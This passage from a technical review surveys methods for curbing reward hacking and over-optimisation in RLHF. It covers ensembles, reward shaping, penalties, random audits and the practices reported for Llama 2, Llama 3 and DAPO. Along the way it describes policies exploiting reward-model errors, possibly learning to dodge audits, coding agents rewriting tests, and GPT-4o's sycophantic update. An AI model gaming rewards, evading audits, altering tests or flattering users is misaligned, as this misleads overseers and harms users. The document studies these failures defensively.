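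The 63.2% has a different problem, because the "true preferences" in that experiment came from the same frozen Llama model that the policy started from. That model rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. A correction that uses these ratings therefore favours answers typical of the starting policy, much as a KL penalty would, and this alone might explain the more truthful answers. The win rates also compare the trained policies only with each other, so they do not show that ordinary training made the starting policy worse.

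### Why the two sets of results differ

Gauthier and colleagues' clearest examples of collapse come from simulations without a language model. In one, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, true quality had a single sharp peak, and the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached the peak. These conditions were very different from those of the Pythia experiment.

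| | Pythia experiment | Neural-network simulation | Llama experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Only the final layer learns |
| Data for each refit | 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons | Latest 50 samples | New comparisons only |
| Reward model's starting point | Same checkpoint every round | Previous version | Previous version |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised model, previous policy or blend | Previous policy | Previous policy |
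| Source of labels | Gold model | True quality | Frozen Llama model |

The size of the reward model explains part of the difference. When Gauthier and colleagues widened the network's layers from 32 units to 256, ordinary training largely stopped collapsing. A model with enough capacity can correct one error without creating another. Larger reward models also helped in the Pythia experiment, especially when the researchers combined several of them or blended policies.

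Keeping old data also helped. In the simulation, enlarging the memory tenfold to 500 samples did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping the full history let ordinary training approach the peak, even with the small network. This agrees with the advantage of pooling in the Pythia experiment. Training on old comparisons keeps the reward model from relearning errors it has already corrected, so the policy cannot return to an exploit that no longer appears in the latest data.

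But old data can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia policies restarted from the supervised model improved even when the reward model saw only the latest comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues always continued training the policy from its current state. The Pythia policies trained that way over-optimised again and failed to recover, which looks much more like alignment collapse. Restarting the policy may be a simpler defence than adding a steering term, but the steering experiments did not include a restarted policy.

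Neither the Pythia experiment nor the simulation tests biased labels. In both, the same source supplied the labels and the final measure of quality, so retraining always moved the reward model towards the right answer. A larger reward model or a full history would not correct a judge's biases.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers who can't afford new judgements may still be able to adapt the reward model to the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this by changing how much each old comparison counts. If π₀ wrote the original answers and π is the current policy, a comparison receives the weight

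w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write one of the answers and half as likely to write the other, the comparison counts 1.5 times as much as before (3 × 0.5). The weighted data are then used in place of comparisons of the current policy's answers.

The argument for reweighting is that the reward model has limited capacity. A model that can't fit human preferences everywhere will make its errors where it has the least data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the original policy's answers, it would be less accurate on the current policy's answers than it could be. Reweighting shifts its accuracy towards the current policy's answers. The researchers proved that if the weights have an upper limit, the weighted estimate approaches the best available reward model for the current policy as the data grow.

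The weights vary enormously because small changes in probability multiply across the tokens of an answer, so a few comparisons could outweigh all the rest. The researchers therefore raised the ratio to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A comparison whose answers had become e⁵⁰ times as likely would then count about 1.05 times as much, and a further adjustment reduced the differences again. At that setting, the weighted data were almost the same as the original data.

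The full method also measured KL divergence from the previous round's policy, as a reference reset does. On Reddit summaries, with about 278,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, it raised Pythia 1B's average win rate over three seeds from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on general instructions were only three to four points.

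A separate set of single-seed runs with Pythia 1B shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the optimiser and value estimates cleared | 60.0 |
| PPO with a moved reference and the first reward model | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the reference accounts for about eight of the twelve points. The weights may not account for all of the remaining four, because a reward model retrained on nearly the same data will make somewhat different random errors, and a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would lose some of that advantage. Making the weights less uniform did not help. The two-stage win rate was 74.4% with a power of 0.001 and 72.2% with a power of 0.03.

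Reweighting also can't show the reward model how people judge kinds of answers that the original policy never wrote.

The same experiments also tested RLP-SPG, which does use the policy's new answers but labels them automatically instead of using the gold model. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. On summaries, Pythia 1B averaged 57.1% with RLP-SPG and 62.9% with PPO, though its results varied widely between seeds. Qwen scored 72.8% with RLP-SPG and 80.5% with PPO. The researchers found no public code for RLP-SPG and wrote their own version, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it. Still, new answers with unreliable labels can evidently be worse than well-labelled old ones.

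### What the new judgements contain

Even accurate judgements can leave out information the reward model needs. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The crowdworkers who supplied the data on harm had tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a sensitive question looks like. More comparisons of the same kind would not have filled this gap. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

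Written feedback gives the scorer more information than a choice between two answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested it on short stories, with Qwen3-8B as both the policy and the scorer. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert, critiquing each story and scoring it out of 100. Training the policy directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points but needed on the order of 100,000 gradings. Training against the original Qwen scorer achieved only 8% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall.

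Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the scorer on the expert's full gradings, starting with 20,000 stories and adding 10,000 from the current policy after every 800 training steps. The policy achieved the whole gain with about a third of the expert gradings. It achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training.

A scorer that learned only the expert's numerical scores, from the same number of stories, did much worse. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Testing the scorer just after an update would not have shown how quickly that agreement would disappear.

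The written critiques may not fully explain why the scorer trained on them was harder to exploit. That scorer also wrote out its reasoning before giving a grade, while the other produced a number directly, and this difference could have contributed. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method, though they saw similar results from full gradings in a second task, planning alignment research experiments, with Claude Haiku 4.5.

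Changing the scorer's instructions took fewer resources than retraining it but was less effective. In the story task, Ye and Benton used the expert's feedback to write new grading guidelines over four rounds. The policy achieved up to 35% of the possible gain, nearly all of it by the end of the first update. After later updates, the scorer gave almost every story a high grade, and its agreement with the expert generally did not return to the original level.

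As in the Pythia experiment, Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. So when they relied on changing the instructions, they asked the expert to grade about 100 new answers every 50 training steps, and updated the scorer once those grades had clearly fallen. These checks and choosing between candidate instructions used most of the expert gradings in that part of the study.

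## Ensembles, bounded rewards and penalties updated during training

During each round, the policy trains against a fixed reward model and can exploit its errors before the next update, even if developers retrain the reward model before every round. Several controls limit the damage by changing how the reward model's score is converted into the reward used for training. Researchers have mostly tested these controls in one long run against an unchanging reward model, so little is known about how well they work over successive rounds.

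### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If the models make different errors, an answer that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

Mean: the average of the scores

Worst case: the lowest score

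Variance-penalised: the average of the scores − λ · their variance

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Overrated by all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

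The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules rank the good answer higher. All three rules fail when every model makes the same error.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

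With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation. The final gold reward was up to 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the mean also avoided over-optimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones.

In 3,000 steps of PPO, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to prevent it. A penalty weight (β) of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

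Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward models. Wolf and colleagues partly answered this in four-round experiments, where combining reward models from successive rounds helped when the models were large enough.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

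Combining these models also required a change to their training. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, one model might score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another does. The lowest score would then depend more on these offsets than on quality. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, using reward models with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. The method of combining the members' scores made little difference.

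Even the more varied ensembles had shared errors that PPO could exploit. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong.

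Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but can agree on wrong scores for answers far from their training data. For example, they may all overrate answers much longer than any they were trained on. The low variance in their scores then wrongly suggests that the scores are reliable.

Ensembles also take more memory and computation than a single reward model, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less of both. Developers can put several scoring layers on one shared model, train a small set of extra weights (known as LoRA) for each member, or average the weights of several reward models into one. But members that share more are more likely to make the same errors.

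### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward limits how much the policy can gain from an answer with an extreme score. In the earlier example, an answer was overrated by 1,000 points. Giving that answer 1% of the time raised the average reward by 10 points, with a KL penalty of only 0.008.

The simplest version is clipping, which replaces any score above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smoother one:

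shaped reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Here y_ref is an answer from the starting policy, and the shaped reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats it. The shaped reward rises quickly over the first few points of lead in unshaped reward, but increasing the lead from five points to ten adds less than 0.007.

The 1,000-point answer can now score at most 1, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary answer. Giving it 1% of the time raises the average score by only 0.005 points, which is less than the KL penalty of 0.008. The best policy under that penalty would give the answer about 0.015% of the time.

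Shaping doesn't change how the reward model ranks answers. If the model scores a padded answer one point above the reference answer, the padding still earns 0.73 instead of 0.5, so the policy can still learn to pad. But shaping removes most of the incentive to keep raising scores that are already high, which Fu and colleagues found less trustworthy. The reward model's implied win rates agreed with a separate judge's until they reached about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became less reliable above that.

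Gemma 2 2B was trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the answers after training with the starting policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one pass through the data.

| Change to the reward | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0 |
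| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7 |
| *ODIN*'s quality score | 0.0 |
| Sigmoid shaping | 70.8 |

Clipping rewards at their running average plus one standard deviation probably failed because the limit rises with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed limit reduced reward hacking, and a lower fixed limit reduced it further.

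Training without an effective control went so badly that win rates were near zero. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw reward wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". *ODIN*'s complete failure is surprising after its good results elsewhere. It was supposed to remove the reward for length, yet its policy's answers were four times as long as the starting policy's. The KL weight was only 0.005, so policies could drift far from answers on which any of these reward models was reliable.

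With that KL weight, even a bounded reward allows very large changes to the model at the exact optimum. Sigmoid shaping probably helped mainly by slowing learning once scores were high. In a second pass through the data, its win rate stayed high while those of rescaling and weight averaging fell. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it improved the best checkpoint only slightly. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, which leaves more time to stop training, and the levelling-off of the reward shows when to stop.

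The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On a second dataset, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 68% to 52% without shaping and ended near 62% with it, while DPO reached 74%. Qwen3 4B did slightly better without shaping, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that shaping mainly helps PPO's critic, a second network that predicts rewards and becomes unstable when they are extreme. GRPO has no critic, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo shaping's compression of the rewards. If two answers lead by five and ten points, their shaped rewards are almost equal, but the division spreads them out again.

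All these runs used a fixed reward model for at most two passes through the data. Over several rounds, the ceiling would stay in place if developers kept the original reference answers. If they took new ones from the latest policy, each round would start again at a reward of 0.5, where an increase in score adds the most reward, and the policy could push the same exploit further. Fu and colleagues did not test either option.

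### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

DPO has no separate reward to cap. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a term that trains the policy to imitate good answers, usually the preferred ones:

Loss = DPO loss − η · log π(y⁺|x)

DPO alone can shift probability to answers that appear in no comparison. If A beat B in the only comparison, the policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving a third answer, C, half the time. The added term is lowest when the policy always gives A. Changing β would not have the same effect, because β changes only the size of the update from each comparison, while the added term also changes its direction.

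Liu and colleagues show that this term is a form of pessimism, in which an imagined opponent chooses the reward model. The opponent must fit the comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise tries to make the policy's answers score badly relative to a set of baseline answers. Lowering the score of A would contradict the comparison, but lowering the score of C would not, so a policy trained against this opponent avoids C.

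The connection to imitation follows from an earlier result: for any reward r, the best policy under a KL penalty earns β · log Z(x) on average, net of the penalty. Besides fitting the comparisons, the opponent therefore tries to minimise

β · log Z(x) − average of r(x, y) over the baseline answers

Replacing r(x, y) with β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x) cancels the Z terms and leaves −β times the average of log π(y|x) over the baseline answers, plus a constant. Minimising this makes the baseline answers more likely, as supervised training does.

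The policy's shortfall against any other policy is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover that other policy's answers well. As with χPO, this protects against gaps in the data but not against biased judges.

Liu and colleagues used one fixed dataset for each starting model and report better results than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. AIPO uses a similar term over several rounds of training, but it also changes the DPO loss in other ways. When the preferred answers come from the policy itself, training it to imitate them could reinforce its existing tendencies.

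### Discounting uncertain advantages

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus its group's average score. Training encourages the answer if the advantage is positive and discourages it if negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue that many harmful updates happen because an error in the reward model gives the advantage the wrong sign. Their method uses only one reward model to estimate how easily the sign could change.

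The last layer of a reward model multiplies a vector of features, h, by a vector of weights to produce the score. For an answer with advantage A, the smallest change in those weights that could flip its sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 12 from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.4, while the second becomes −0.6, so training now discourages that answer.

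Ono and colleagues compared this with other controls on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The table gives each policy's win rate, in percent, against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by a gold model. AdvPO is the single-model method from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization*, and BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
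| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Discounted advantages | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

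Discounting advantages did best in five of the six settings, though some margins were small. It took about as long per step as GRPO alone. For Pythia 1B, its final gold reward was higher than the peak of the ordinary run, so stopping that run early, even at the perfect time, would not have matched it. The ensemble did worse than GRPO alone in all four tests on summaries. Its three reward models were smaller, to keep the total size equal, but using larger ones did not help Pythia 1B.

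The comparison may overstate the new method's benefit because the KL penalty was weak. With β at 0.01, ordinary training scored 21.0% for Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues had reached 62.2% on the same task with a fixed reference model and a larger β. Their set-up differed in other ways, but a stronger KL penalty might achieve much of the new method's gain. At a β of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without discounting.

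The method also can't detect the reward model's confident errors. If the reward model strongly overrates padding, padded answers can have a large Δ and keep nearly all their weight. Ono and colleagues tested the method in single long runs with a fixed reward model, so it is unclear whether retraining the reward model each round would add to the benefit or make the method unnecessary.

### Penalties written by a language model

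The controls above don't identify what the policy is exploiting. Dynalize, a method from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, looks for specific exploits while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty each time, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller judge model then checks every answer:

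reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that apply to the answer)

The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first task was to write a counsellor's next reply in clinical counselling, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The second was to write short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

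| | Reward model only | Dynalize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Dynalize's final scores exceeded the best scores of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early could not have matched them. But its scores fell from their peaks, which suggests that some over-optimisation remained. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks. Two other judges confirmed the MindEval result, but only GLM 5.2 judged the stories.

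Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to include the word "galactic". Habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of training on stories, 59% of the reasoning texts named the Reddit forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

Dynalize found 20 habits to penalise in counselling. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but some common ones persisted at low rates, including stacked questions, conversational filler and telling patients what they had realised before they said so. A penalty of 0.5 points may be too small when a habit raises the reward model's score by more than that. In creative writing, the method dropped a penalty for excessive length and later had to restore it.

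Most of the improvement on MindEval was in style. Near the end of training, the rating for natural, unformulaic communication was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without, while the rating for clinical accuracy was 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without. The proposing model has no measure of true quality, so it can penalise only the flaws it detects.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether retraining the reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. The new reward model's accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one. A policy trained against the new model still over-optimised, mostly through different habits, as can also happen after a length penalty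 is introduced.

This is limited evidence against retraining. The new pairs contained no fresh human judgements, and the old reward model helped choose the preferred answers, so its other errors could carry over. The experiment also included only one retraining. Baldo and colleagues updated the penalties many times within a single run per setting, but did not carry a policy and its penalties through successive rounds.

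### Random audits

Developers may have a trustworthy scorer that is too expensive to use on every answer. In their rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues used such a scorer to audit a random share of answers during training. Unaudited answers received the proxy reward as usual. An audited answer received

gold reward − F · max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − τ)

The tolerance τ allows for ordinary disagreement between the two scores, and F sets the size of the penalty for any gap larger than τ. Rewards are measured in standard deviations.

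Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and τ is 1. The excess gap is 0.5. If 2% of answers are audited and F is 50, an audited answer receives 0.5 − 25, or −24.5. If 20% are audited and F is 5, it receives 0.5 − 2.5, or −2. The expected fine is 0.5 in both cases.

The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B for 600 steps against a proxy from the same model family. Because the audits put the gold reward into training, the researchers relied mainly on two separate judge models to compare the final answers with those of the starting policy.

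| Condition | Judged win rate (%) | Gold reward | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | 66.6 | 1.67 | 424 |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 67.2 | 1.72 | 479 |
| 5% audited, F = 20 | 70.9 | 1.71 | 416 |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 71.4 | 1.90 | 504 |
| 5% audited, no fine | 68.0 | 1.73 | 423 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 75.7 | 2.24 | 525 |
| Length penalty | 60.4 | 1.27 | 152 |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4 | 1.78 | 728 |

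Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Across the three audit rates with equal expected fines, a tenfold increase in audit rate raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This is partly because a few huge fines can dominate an update. More frequent audits also expose the policy to more of the gold reward. At a 5% audit rate, auditing without fines gave about a third of the gain, so the fines also contributed, but there was no equivalent test at 20%.

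The researchers also tried targeted audits, which checked answers that the policy's proxy scored much higher than a proxy from another model family did. Training with these audits gave a win rate of 73.1%, though they covered 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, they were about as effective as random ones. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

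The length penalty made answers worse according to both the judges and the gold reward. Wang and colleagues had chosen its strength in 150-step trials, where answers stayed close to the starting policy's average of 240 tokens. By step 600, the same penalty had cut the average to 152 tokens. A penalty that works early in a run can therefore become too strong later.

The ensemble's result is less clear. The ensemble used the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. The judges rated its policy below the one trained without audits, but its gold reward was slightly higher. Its win rate also varied considerably between the two training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The policy may have written longer answers to include both the confident details that the Qwen proxy rewarded and the signs of diligence that the Llama proxy rewarded.

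Wang and colleagues did not test audits over repeated rounds or retrain the proxy. Auditing 5% of answers took about 15,000 gold scores in one run. Developers could instead use such scores to retrain the reward model, but no experiment here compares the two uses.

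## What developers report using in released models

Most tests of these controls use small policies and change one control at a time, whereas developers of released models train much larger policies and combine several controls. These developers report which controls they used and what still went wrong, but rarely how much any single control helped.

### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model with RLHF. Annotators compared more than a million pairs of answers in weekly batches. Before training each version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' answers, as Bai and colleagues had done at Anthropic.

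Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score as the reward for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. For all other answers, it used the helpfulness score. Because only one score counts for any given answer, this arrangement can't catch one model's errors the way an ensemble can.

Through the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. It then added PPO with a KL penalty towards the original policy. The penalty strength β was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Meta rescaled the rewards before applying the penalty. If one point of rescaled reward is one standard deviation, the larger models' penalty for a KL divergence of 100 nats was only half a standard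 deviation. Meta found the penalty useful for stability and for reducing reward hacking, but it gives no figures. It also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop each PPO run, which further limited drift.

The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Each version started again from the base model, and the third learned only from the second version's answers. If the second version rarely produced a good rhyme, the third had few to imitate. From then on, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but again gives no figures.

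The model probably got worse at rhyming because of forgetting rather than over-optimisation, since nothing suggests that the reward model scored poems higher when they didn't rhyme. Meta noticed the decline by reading the model's answers, and could easily have missed it in an average reward over many kinds of prompt.

The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also changed between versions. When Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers per prompt from the RLHF model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3. Meta advises readjusting it as training proceeds. A developer who kept the old setting might collect less varied answers in each round.

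To check its reward models, Meta compared them with a more general one trained on public data. It found no divergence between them and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. However, the latest version of Meta's model had a smaller lead over ChatGPT with other judges than with Meta's own reward models. It won just over 60% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. On a different set of prompts, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons a tie, leaving 32.5% for ChatGPT.

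### Llama 3

A year later, Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a switch from PPO to DPO, which needed less computation at that size and did better on tests of following instructions. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, typically from 10 to 30 candidates. Meta then trained the model to imitate these and other good answers, and finally applied DPO with β set to 0.1.

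Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which better matched the current policy's answers. The first choice agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling old and new comparisons works best for reward models. Meta left out pairs in which annotators only slightly preferred one answer.

One of Meta's two changes to the DPO loss added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the policy to make the preferred answer more likely. Ordinary DPO doesn't ensure this, because its loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training makes the preferred answer e⁵ (about 150) times less likely and the rejected one e²⁵ times less likely. With β at 0.1, the margin grows by 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The added term counteracts the drop in the preferred answer's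 probability. It has the same form as the imitation term that Liu, Lu and colleagues justified as a form of pessimism, but Meta said it used the term because it stabilised training and preserved the format of answers.

The other change removed formatting tokens, such as the markers that end an answer, from the loss. When the loss included these tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesises that this happens because the same markers appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Neither change addresses answer length.

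Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, at the reward-model, supervised and DPO stages. It also cleaned the data with hand-written rules, which work only for habits that someone has already noticed. Early rounds had produced too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limited how often they appeared in the training data.

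Meta scored training examples with both its reward model and Llama 3 itself, and the two often disagreed. It kept an example if either scorer rated it highly, because this found more of the good examples in an internal test. This filter is less cautious than the ensembles in the research literature because it lets through answers that only one scorer overrates, which a worst-case ensemble would reject.

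Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated code against tests, sent any errors back to the model for correction, and kept only the conversations that ended in code that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

### Dropping the KL penalty for checkable answers

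Some developers have since stopped using a KL penalty when a program can check the answers. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They avoided a learned reward model because such models are prone to reward hacking. They also removed the KL penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point.

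The algorithm still limited the size of each update, but the researchers raised the upper limit so that the probability of rare tokens could increase faster. They also used a length penalty that rose steadily from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5 points instead of 1.

Ackermann and colleagues cite the technical reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two other families of models, as examples of dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that some developers use the penalty when training reasoning models on verifiable rewards. It adds that GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO's reward rescaling doesn't affect it, so the same β can correspond to quite different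 penalty strengths in two developers' reports.

A developer may also drop the penalty for reasons unrelated to over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and maths problems, says the team did so because the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. The team also multiplied the accuracy and format rewards instead of adding them, so a neatly formatted wrong answer received no reward. That removes the incentive to put format first, a problem Ackermann and colleagues had seen in their maths experiments.

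### Why learned rewards are different

When a program can check answers, for example by comparing two integers, its accuracy doesn't depend on how far the policy has drifted, so the KL penalty restricts learning while preventing few scoring errors. A learned reward, however, becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, and dropping the penalty removes a limit on that drift. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this with both reward models and judge models.

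Success in training on maths without a KL penalty is therefore poor evidence that developers can drop the penalty when training for helpfulness or style. Keeping the penalty may not prevent reward hacking, though. Liu and colleagues saw similar reward hacking of a judge model at every KL weight they tried, up to 0.1.

A model can earn even a checkable reward without solving the problem properly. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues points out that checking only the final answer can encourage guesses and invented reasoning. Programming agents may rewrite the tests meant to check their code. *DAPO* turned answers into integers to make them easier to check. If the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. If the correct answer is (3 + √5)/2, the wrong answer (1 + √7)/2 gives the same total, 10.

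Developers commonly use both preference training and training on checkable answers to produce a modern model, so when one reports dropping the KL penalty, it matters which step they dropped it from.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure with learned rewards in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

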